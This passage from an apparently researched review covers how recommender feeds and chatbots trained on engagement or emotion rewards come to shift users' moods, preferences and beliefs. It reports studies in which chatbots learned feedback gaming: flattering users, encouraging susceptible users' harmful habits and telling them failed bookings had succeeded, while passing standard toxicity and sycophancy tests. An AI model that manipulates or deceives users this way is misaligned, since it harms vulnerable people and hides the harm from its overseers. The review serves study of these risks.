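The third effect works the other way, because a longer horizon can include later losses that a short one leaves out. A feed optimized only for the next click shows clickbait, which makes the user trust the feed less and value all its recommendations less. A feed optimized over more steps shows ordinary news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no future clicks to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues the test succeeded. By the same logic, a longer horizon would make a feed less likely to provoke anger if angry users replied more today but deleted the app next month.

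These effects can combine to make a medium-length horizon the worst. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as its benefit wears off, while leaving the user alone earns 1 every step. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could also make a slower strategy optimal, such as encouraging addiction.

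Developers may not know how far ahead their system effectively plans, because that can depend on the period its measure of success covers. A feed can pick each video without any explicit planning, yet rank videos by how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The feed learns to make these predictions from what happened after earlier recommendations, including changes in the viewers. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps deploying and retraining the feed, and its predictions are accurate enough, it comes to choose videos as a system planning for the whole session would.

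OpenAI had to reconsider the time horizon of its training goals after an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version released on April 25, 2025 validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help if users come to resent a chatbot that fed their anger, as they might resent clickbait. But if they come to depend on it and report being satisfied, training for long-term satisfaction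 would reward the same behaviour.

### Rewarding emotion directly

Some researchers reward a chatbot for the user's emotion instead of for clicks or ratings. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train a small Qwen language model to comfort people. They instructed it to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user from a script that set out a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the reply would make that user feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. A conversation lasted at most ten turns, and the reward was the final score divided by 100.

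On a test of emotional support, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with the user's score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model got only slightly worse at mathematics, but its style moved from −4.5 to about +4.1 on a scale from −5 (solving problems) to +5 (showing empathy). Praise became much more common, deeply empathetic replies became more than eight times as frequent, and advice stayed rare.

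Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. A more cautious reading is that the model learned what raises the score by the end of ten turns. Advice would earn no extra reward for helping someone a week later, because the simulation ends with the conversation. By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so the model was tested with the same simulator it had trained with. The result also depends on the simulated users' temperament. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with more reserved and demanding users, it scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and it did worse even when they tested it on demanding users.

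They call their reward "verifiable" because the score follows from explicit reasoning about a fixed character. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that emotional support is inherently non-verifiable, since no single reply is correct. It also criticises reward schemes that keep the same priorities throughout a conversation, because a person may need reassurance first, then understanding, and practical guidance only later.

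Other researchers have changed when the reward arrives. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the final outcome. *MICA* (2026) measures how far the user is from having all their needs met, and rewards each reply for how much it shortens that distance. A reply that shortens the distance by 20 earns 20 points and one that lengthens it by 20 loses 20, so upsetting a user in order to console them gains nothing overall. If the scheme rewarded every improvement without penalising setbacks, that strategy would increase the total reward.

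Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, instead changed whom the model practises on. Their program favours the kinds of simulated user whom the current model satisfies about half the time. These kinds differ in how readily the users open up, how upset they are and how much they trust the chatbot. A newer Qwen model rose from 53.87 to 79.24 on the same kind of test, 7.23 points more than with an even mix of users. Wei and colleagues did not train the simulated users. If they had, the score might have risen only because the users had become easier to please.

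A reward like the one in *RLVER* creates an influence incentive that is clear without a theorem, because the model can score well only by changing the user's emotions. It also rewards convergence, since the best final score is 100 whatever mood the user started in. It does not reward persistence, because the model gains nothing if the user still feels better the day after the conversation or comes back.

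### From an incentive to actual behaviour

An influence incentive describes the best possible policy, which real training rarely finds. A system will act on the incentive only if the user's emotions affect its reward, it can change those emotions for long enough, and training finds a policy that does so.

The simulations build in a link between emotion and reward, but for ordinary products that link needs evidence. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for empathy, assumes that what people want from a chatbot varies with their health, recent events and passing moods. This is plausible, but it is not a finding. Such links can be weak when researchers measure them. In Garcia and colleagues' reading studies, for example, arousal was only weakly linked to the wish to join a discussion.

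Systems can change users' emotions, since even forum threads did so in those studies. It is much less clear whether the change lasts long enough to increase the system's reward. Those readers' feelings faded within minutes, whereas the feed example assumes that anxiety lasts until the next session. If it always faded first, every session of alarming posts would score −2, and making the user anxious would never increase the reward. If it lasted with probability p, a feed that kept showing alarming posts would score an average of 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, in each later session. That exceeds the 1 point for leaving the user calm only if p is above 0.6. The incentive is therefore more plausible for a low mood that lasts weeks, or for a habit of checking the news, than for brief anger.

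The best evidence on what chatbots learn from training comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the chatbot's replies would receive a heart from the user, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies also became more cheerful, but the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

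The training clearly found ways to earn more of an emotional signal, but one of them exploited the timing of that signal. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the larger weight on hearts used the word in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A system trying to keep users emotionally hooked would be unlikely to push them to leave.

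Hearts are also rare, at about 1 in 1,000 replies, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 more per 100,000. They show that users liked certain replies, but Han and colleagues did not measure how anyone felt afterwards. Their method generated four candidate replies to a prompt, scored them and trained on the best, so it could not reward a reply for changing the user in a way that led to more hearts a week later. By contrast, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that in simulations where some users could be manipulated, chatbots reliably learned to manipulate them.

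## Simulations of AI systems that change their users

In a simulation, researchers can read a user's state of mind exactly and run the same user again with a different system. But they have to write the rules for how users change, so the results show what follows from those rules, not whether real people change the same way. Simulations can still help test whether a system in training will find an opportunity to change its users, which the theory of incentives leaves open.

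### A recommender that moves users around a circle

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences are points on a circle, like directions on a compass. Each item of content is also a point on the circle, and a user's engagement with it is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. A perfect match gives an engagement of 1, an item 60 degrees away gives 0.5, and an item on the opposite side gives −1.

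At each step the recommender shows a mix of items and the user picks one. Users tend to pick items close to their preference, and how consistently they do so depends on where their preference lies on the circle. Carroll and colleagues built in two peaks of consistency, a lower one at 80 degrees and a higher one at 270. If offered an even mix of all content, a user at 80 degrees would average about 0.45 points per choice and a user at 270 degrees about 0.86, so the recommender scores higher with more predictable users.

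The simulated user then expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and shifts toward preferences that such feeds would satisfy. The user's current preferences still influence the new ones much more than this expectation does, and the change is partly random.

The users started at around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. When the recommender showed an even mix of everything, most drifted toward the nearer peak, at 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement (the "real-time reward" of the previous section) drove them the other way and concentrated them around 270. A myopic recommender had the same effect, but much weaker.

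This looks like convergence, the third of the four claims, but Carroll and colleagues built the two peaks into the simulation as assumptions. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that real settings may lack this property. The training did find the peak with the higher reward on its own, although that peak lay 140 degrees away and users left alone drifted in the opposite direction.

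The simulation also concerned preference, not mood, so it doesn't show that a recommender could exploit moods in the same way.

### Forecasting the shift and penalising it

A company can record what it showed users and what they chose, but it can't record their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preference from the items shown and chosen so far. They trained it on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. A fixed rule converts the network's estimate into a forecast of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the forecasts fit the simulated users' choices.

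To predict a new recommender's effect, the researchers let it select some items, drew a user's choice from the network's forecast, added the items and the choice to the history, and repeated. Averaging many runs gives the likely path of users' preferences before any real user meets the new system. The method depends on knowing how preferences lead to choices. In their tests, a somewhat wrong rule for this did little damage, but a more inaccurate one gave worse results.

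The researchers also needed a way to judge a shift. They didn't try to define a good one. They named two shifts that they were fairly willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and measured how far the actual shift departed from each. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they change as they would have with the recommender that shows an even mix, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The distance is:

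D = Σ (value of the chosen item to the actual user − its value to the same user after a safe shift)

Suppose the recommender has moved a user from 130 to 270 degrees, and the user picks an item at 270. The item is worth 1 point to the user now but would have been worth −0.77 at the start, so that step adds 1.77 to the first distance. Suppose also that the user would have drifted to 80 degrees without the recommender. The item would then have been worth −0.98, so the step adds 1.98 to the second distance.

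The penalised training goal subtracts both distances from engagement. After some algebra, this amounts to adding up an item's value to the user as they are, as they were, and as they would have become. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight, with these results:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by undisturbed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
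| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but judging by their starting preferences, users would have found what they chose worthless on balance. With the penalty, it had by far the highest sum, though this result is partly circular because the system was trained to maximise exactly that sum. The loss of engagement is more informative. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would not.

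These figures come from training and scoring the systems with the simulation's true rules. When the researchers instead trained them on users simulated by the network, the penalised recommender still scored far higher under the true rules, at 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly, but they put the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice its true score, which made it look much less harmful than it was.

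### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

A system that counts only the next reward should gain nothing from changing its users, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues found that this protection can fail even when the reward stays the same. They call an incentive *hidden* if the system doesn't act on it, and *revealed* if the system would learn to.

One test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating adds one point to the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating resembles changing a user because it lowers the current score but raises later ones. A program that learns only from the current round should always defect, and with ordinary training it did.

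Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but in large populations with frequent replacement, the copies often cooperated. A copy that had cooperated earlier was benefiting from it by the time the worst copies were replaced, so it was more likely to survive.

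This happened even when selection took place after every round, because a copy that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a moment ago. The same correlation can distort what a program learns even when it isn't part of a population. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past results, kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had to arrange its starting conditions to make this possible.

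A second test involved forecasting two numbers that both averaged zero. Inflating the forecast of one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training produced unbiased forecasts, while population-based training often produced inflated ones.

Companies may do something similar without calling it population-based training. If a company tests several versions of a feed on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the best results at the end of the month, it may select a version that has changed its users, even if every version ranks posts only to get the next click.

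Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which the copies take turns in one another's environments, so the benefit of a copy's investment goes to whichever copy comes next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, except that small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

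The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The recommender's only goal was to predict clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Swapping had no noticeable effect on these changes, probably because the copies' audiences grew so different that a recommender suited to one was wrong for another.

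The shifts were built into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection increased them. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, this happened only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that, selection was associated with smaller shifts, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence.

After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Much of this apparent convergence came from the other types visiting less and less.

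### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

Williams and Carroll ran the corresponding experiment on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In most settings, the same model also played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then retrained the chatbot on both.

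The simulations covered four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in each within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot encouraged gambling, drinking and other habits that users were struggling with. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It played down the risks when users asked about harmful choices, and it agreed with political views, however extreme.

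At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so Williams and Carroll made only some users susceptible. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

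The chatbot did not need the notes to treat the two kinds of user differently. In a further test, both kinds began in exactly the same way, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

A company could easily miss harmful replies if only 2% of users get them and the rest get good ones, because the average reply hardly changes. When 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit) showed no difference from the original model.

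Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to notice.

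These results don't show that a chatbot changes how people feel. Williams and Carroll call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to the user. The susceptible users were susceptible from the start, and the chatbot learned to recognise and exploit them. Most of the conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and didn't increase the harmful behaviour much. The results therefore provide little evidence about slow changes in mood, although better training methods might produce them.

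The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards, and nobody knows how many real users would reward such replies. Some evidence suggests that real ratings have similar flaws. In Han and colleagues' data from Meta's chatbot, the model trained to predict hearts sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Developers may also rely more on simulated users in future. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on language models that compete for audiences, points to a growing body of work that finds promise in optimising models this way.

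### Why a careful reasoner can still be misled

Users in therapy-like conversations often tell the chatbot what they believe, and a sycophantic chatbot tends to confirm it. Some people have become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations of this kind. Several models from 2026 show that careful thinking isn't enough to prevent this.

The models use an ideal *Bayesian* reasoner, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose a man gives even odds that he has discovered a new law of physics, and assumes that a supportive reply is twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. One such reply moves the odds to 2 to 1, and five move them to 32 to 1, or 97%. His arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot would have supported him either way, so the replies were not evidence and he should still be at 50%.

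*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) builds on simulations of a user who takes every chatbot reply as impartial. In each round, the user states an opinion. With a fixed probability, the chatbot chooses the reply that best validates that opinion, and otherwise it replies impartially. When the chatbot validates more often, a larger share of simulated users end up nearly certain of something false.

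The same simulations tested two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from saying anything untrue. Fewer users were misled, but the number still rose with sycophancy, and the rise was detectable even when only one reply in ten was chosen to please. A chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. If the man hears only the five facts that support his theory, and not the five equally strong ones against it, he will again reach 97%.

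The other remedy was to warn users. A warned user estimates how sycophantic the chatbot is as well as whether the belief is true. Warnings also reduced the number of users misled at every level of sycophancy, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, more users were still misled than with an impartial chatbot. Beyond about 60%, the danger declined because the flattery became obvious, so a warned user is at more risk from occasional flattery than from constant flattery.

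Even when the chatbot was truthful and users were warned, the risk still rose once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that could invent things, apparently because a biased selection of facts is harder to detect than convenient inventions.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a related result about groups of users. Suppose the early evidence leaves everyone 70% sure of one explanation and 30% sure of another. Each user states a guess, choosing the first explanation 70% of the time, and the chatbot supplies examples that fit the guess. In the end, about 70% of users are certain of the first explanation and 30% are certain of the second, but the average belief is the same as before and the group has learned nothing.

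They also tested this on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave another example. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot had no special instructions about which examples to give, only 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% among people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. These two chatbots also had similar effects on participants' confidence.

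Examples chosen to contradict a participant's guess helped more than examples chosen to confirm it, 14.1% against 8.4%, but the difference could be due to chance and should have been much larger. Avoiding agreement may matter less than showing people a wide range of cases. The task also took about five minutes and involved a rule in which nobody had an emotional stake.

### What escape takes

The Bayesian simulations show how people get into a false belief. Ghosh and colleagues' model says more about how they might get out. It follows H, the logarithm of the odds that a person gives to a false belief, so H is 0 at even odds and positive when the person leans toward the falsehood:

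rate of change of H = r₁(1 + e^−H) − r₂(1 + e^H) + aH − kI

The first two terms describe the person without the chatbot, where r₁ is their tendency to move toward the false belief and r₂ is their tendency to move away from it. The feedback, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's susceptibility to flattery, so it is zero if either is zero. The last term is outside evidence. Its authenticity, I, varies randomly around an average, and k is how much weight the person gives the evidence.

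Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5 and there is no outside evidence. If a is below 1, the person returns to even odds between the false belief and the true one. If a is above 1, a slight lean toward either belief grows. At a = 2, the person settles at about 90% confidence in one of them.

Steady evidence can remove the false state if it is strong enough. With these values, kI has to exceed about 0.33 when a is 1.5, 0.90 when a is 2, and 2.46 when a is 3. Doubling the feedback from 1.5 to 3 therefore requires evidence more than seven times as strong. The evidence can stop once the person leans toward the truth, because the chatbot then echoes that leaning and keeps them there.

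The evidence also varies at random, so a lucky run of it can free someone even when its average strength is too low to do so, and an unlucky run can trap someone who was doing well. Neither state is permanent in this version of the model, and the feedback changes how likely the person is to be in each.

The outlook is worse if the chatbot selects true facts to suit the user, because *I* then moves with the user's belief and the last term strengthens the feedback instead of opposing it. Trusting cited sources then adds to the problem, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking the sources themselves. They also suggest testing for sycophancy by starting several separate conversations from an undecided position, leaning slightly one way in some and slightly the other way in the rest. If the chatbot offers contradictory evidence to match each leaning, it is probably echoing the user.

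Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the model to data, and it doesn't quite support their description of convictions as "unshakeable". With the values above, *a* would have to be almost 11 to reach 99% confidence. Real conversations provide some support for the basic loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model of mutual influence fit chat logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user.

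### From belief to emotion

Belief spirals could affect users' emotions even without an emotional loop. If a chatbot convinces a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, he will probably be frightened, and may stay frightened for as long as he believes it. Researchers would have to change the models to explain moods that don't rest on a particular belief.

The Bayesian models would need the most changes to simulate moods. They measure error by distance from the truth, and a mood isn't true or false. The natural replacement for truth is how the person would have felt without the chatbot, but that is harder to find out than whether a factual belief, such as having discovered a law of physics, is correct. The models also leave out forgetting, so five supportive replies count for as much a year later as on the day, whereas the lift in mood from five kind messages fades.

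Ghosh and colleagues' equation is easier to apply to mood, and part of it suits mood better than belief. In the equation, a person without a chatbot or outside evidence drifts back to a resting level. Moods do this, but people don't usually return to even odds on a question just because they have stopped discussing it. With enough feedback, two stable states replace the resting level, as in the earlier example of a system that amplifies moods.

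However, the feedback would need an emotional meaning. Chatbots do seem to echo emotions too. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that companion chatbots mirrored users' emotions far more often than chance, and that their own expressions of emotion intensified after a user's outburst. A model also needs to include the effect of this mirroring on the user. A sad person who receives a sad reply might feel worse, or might feel understood and recover sooner. In the second case, *a* would be negative, and stronger mirroring would bring the person back to their baseline faster.

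Some simulated users have emotions that carry over from one message to the next. In *EIBench*, the user has levels of anger and trust. A token gesture from the chatbot changes them by 1 or 2 points, a reply that deals with the actual complaint by 3 to 5, and an exceptionally good or bad reply by 6 to 8. A strategy such as reassurance loses its effect after the second or third use. The belief models don't include this effect.

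Designers choose the numbers in these simulations, and their choices can decide the result. One of Wang and colleagues' simulated users cheered up in response to general encouragement, even when the chatbot ignored what the user had come for. Another improved only when the chatbot addressed the user's goal. Whether a simulation suggests that encouragement alone can keep people happy therefore depends on which kind of user it includes.

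Carroll and colleagues' method avoids this problem in principle, because it uses records of users' behavior to learn how users change. The method relies on a rule linking preferences to choices, so applying it to emotion would require a rule linking mood to clicks or messages. That link may be weak, as it was between the forum readers' arousal and their wish to join in. To find the rule, researchers would need people to report their moods while using the system.

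## Experiments on social media feeds and their readers' emotions

In the best-known experiment on a feed and its readers' emotions, Facebook tested changes to the news feed on 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The researchers did not ask users how they felt. According to Social Work Today's *Emotional Contagion Sweeps Facebook, Finds New Study* (2014), people who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words in their own updates, while those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) concluded in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that emotions had spread to readers without their awareness.

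The effects were tiny, all below 0.1% according to The Society Pages, and with a sample that large even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood. PsyPost pointed out that pasted text or sarcastic remarks could produce a change this small. People may also write more sombrely out of tact when their friends are sad, without feeling any different.

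The public argument was mostly about consent. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* explains that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. The journal soon published an "editorial expression of concern". According to Discover Magazine, the journal admitted in it that participants may not have known about the experiment and had no chance to opt out. The later experiments described here recruited volunteers, and several asked them directly about their feelings.

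### What engagement ranking selects

A feed ranked by predicted engagement might be emotional because of the ranking or because its user follows emotional people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and rated the emotions each author expressed and the emotions each tweet made them feel.

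Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than the chronological tweets. Readers also felt more of all four emotions in the survey, with increases of 0.27 standard deviations for anger, 0.12 each for anxiety and happiness, and 0.09 for sadness. Among political tweets, anger increased far more than any other emotion, by 0.75 in the tweets and 0.37 in their readers. In standard deviations, readers' negative feelings increased by roughly half as much as the negative feelings expressed in the tweets.

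The ranking algorithm selected tweets that stirred both pleasant and unpleasant emotions more strongly. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms test their ranking algorithms partly on whether users come back, and pleasant feelings seemed likely to bring them back.

However, each person in this study rated about twenty tweets one at a time, with tweets from the two feeds mixed together. The ratings therefore measure reactions to single tweets, not the mood someone would be in after an hour of reading one feed or the other.

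In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues compared whole feeds on Bluesky, a social network whose custom feeds let them control what users saw. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of the large platforms, one was chronological, and the third was the researchers' own design.

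Relative to the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives the increase in political posts after the election as 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% probably applies to moral outrage. The election alone could have made the effect larger by giving the ranking more outrage to select, so the growth doesn't establish that a feedback loop was strengthening.

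People on the engagement feed also came to think that others in their network disliked the opposing party more. The weekly surveys asked about these perceptions, partisan animosity and how much people enjoyed Bluesky, so they are better evidence of how users saw others than of how angry users were themselves.

### Two other ways to rank posts

Engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want. Stanford researchers compared the algorithmic and followed-account feeds of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) with the users' answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values. According to the university's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, X was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. In Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter users rated engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but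 rated engagement-ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18.

A platform could instead rank by *stated preference*, meaning what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this using participants' existing ratings of whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and built a new feed for each person from the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with the engagement feed, these tweets made readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile to political opponents.

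The feed became more pleasant largely by removing what its reader disagreed with, which made it more one-sided. A left-wing user, for example, would see fewer tweets from the right and fewer attacks on the left, but about as many attacks on the right as before. When the researchers broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell much further and the feed did not become more one-sided.

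The emotional benefit is partly built into the method. Each person rated in the same survey how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it, so choosing the tweets they liked at that moment will almost inevitably favour ones that cheered them up. Milli and colleagues also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

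A small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, and engagement ranking makes those users even more prominent. Brady and colleagues' own design, the "diversified extremity" feed, makes them less prominent. Descriptions of how it does this differ. Northwestern University says the feed demotes very frequent posters, makes toxic posts less likely to appear and makes constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight says it does not judge content and only reduces the visibility of accounts that engagement ranking over-amplifies. If the second description is right, a platform could greatly reduce hostility without having to identify hostile posts.

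In either case, users of this feed saw less outrage and toxicity than users of the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so people on a more politically mixed network might respond differently.

### Moods while people scroll

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked people about their feelings while they used a feed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans completed a ten-day experiment on X. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostility toward the other party or toward democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged any post with at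 least four of them.

The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added flagged posts to the feeds of others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged. People in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their controls, and people in the second saw 23% more.

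People occasionally rated one positive and one negative emotion from 0 to 100 in a short survey that appeared among the posts. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.05 points lower than the control group and their sadness 3.68 points lower. Those who saw more hostile posts rated their anger 5.13 points higher and their sadness 4.38 points higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

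These results suggest that hostile posts mainly lower valence, because anger and sadness moved in the same direction even though anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. In Garcia and colleagues' study, by contrast, forum threads raised readers' arousal whether the threads were positive or negative.

Adding a few hostile posts had as large an effect as removing almost all of them, probably because of where the surveys appeared. In the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the survey appeared where a hostile post would have been, while its control group saw the post and then the survey. In the group that saw more, the survey came after an added hostile post, while its control group saw the survey without that post. Both comparisons therefore come close to measuring the effect of one hostile post on someone who has just scrolled past it.

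After the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions and concluded that the changes were probably short-lived. That may be true, but the final survey wasn't suited to testing it. It asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media over the previous week. A person whose anger had faded within minutes and one whose anger had lasted all evening could easily have given the same answer. To measure how quickly the anger faded, researchers would have had to ask again an hour later and the next morning.

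The changes in people's opinions of the other party did last at least until the final survey, taken the day after the experiment. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Political scientists call dislike of the other party *affective polarization*, but it is an attitude toward a group of people, and someone in a good mood can still hold it.

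When asked afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Do hostile posts earn more engagement?

Engagement training rewards a feed for making people angry only if anger, or something that comes with it, increases engagement. Experiments have had mixed results on whether it does. In Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 draft, neither change to the feed significantly affected visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The final version was published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and both ScienceBlog and The Decoder describe a small loss of engagement in their reports on it. People who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts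 in total, but according to ScienceBlog they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

The distinction between total time and rates matters because of how platforms train their feeds. Training a feed to maximize minutes spent could lead it to show hostile posts, whereas training it to maximize the chance of a like on each post might not.

The effect also varies between platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of less divisive feed on 9,386 people over six months. On average, the new feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12. They increased it on X by 19 seconds, so X's existing ranking was apparently not the best even for holding users' attention.

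In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Hostility itself may therefore not attract engagement, and an engagement-ranked feed could show a lot of hostility simply because it shows a lot of politics. None of these experiments isolated the effect of users' own anger on what they then clicked.

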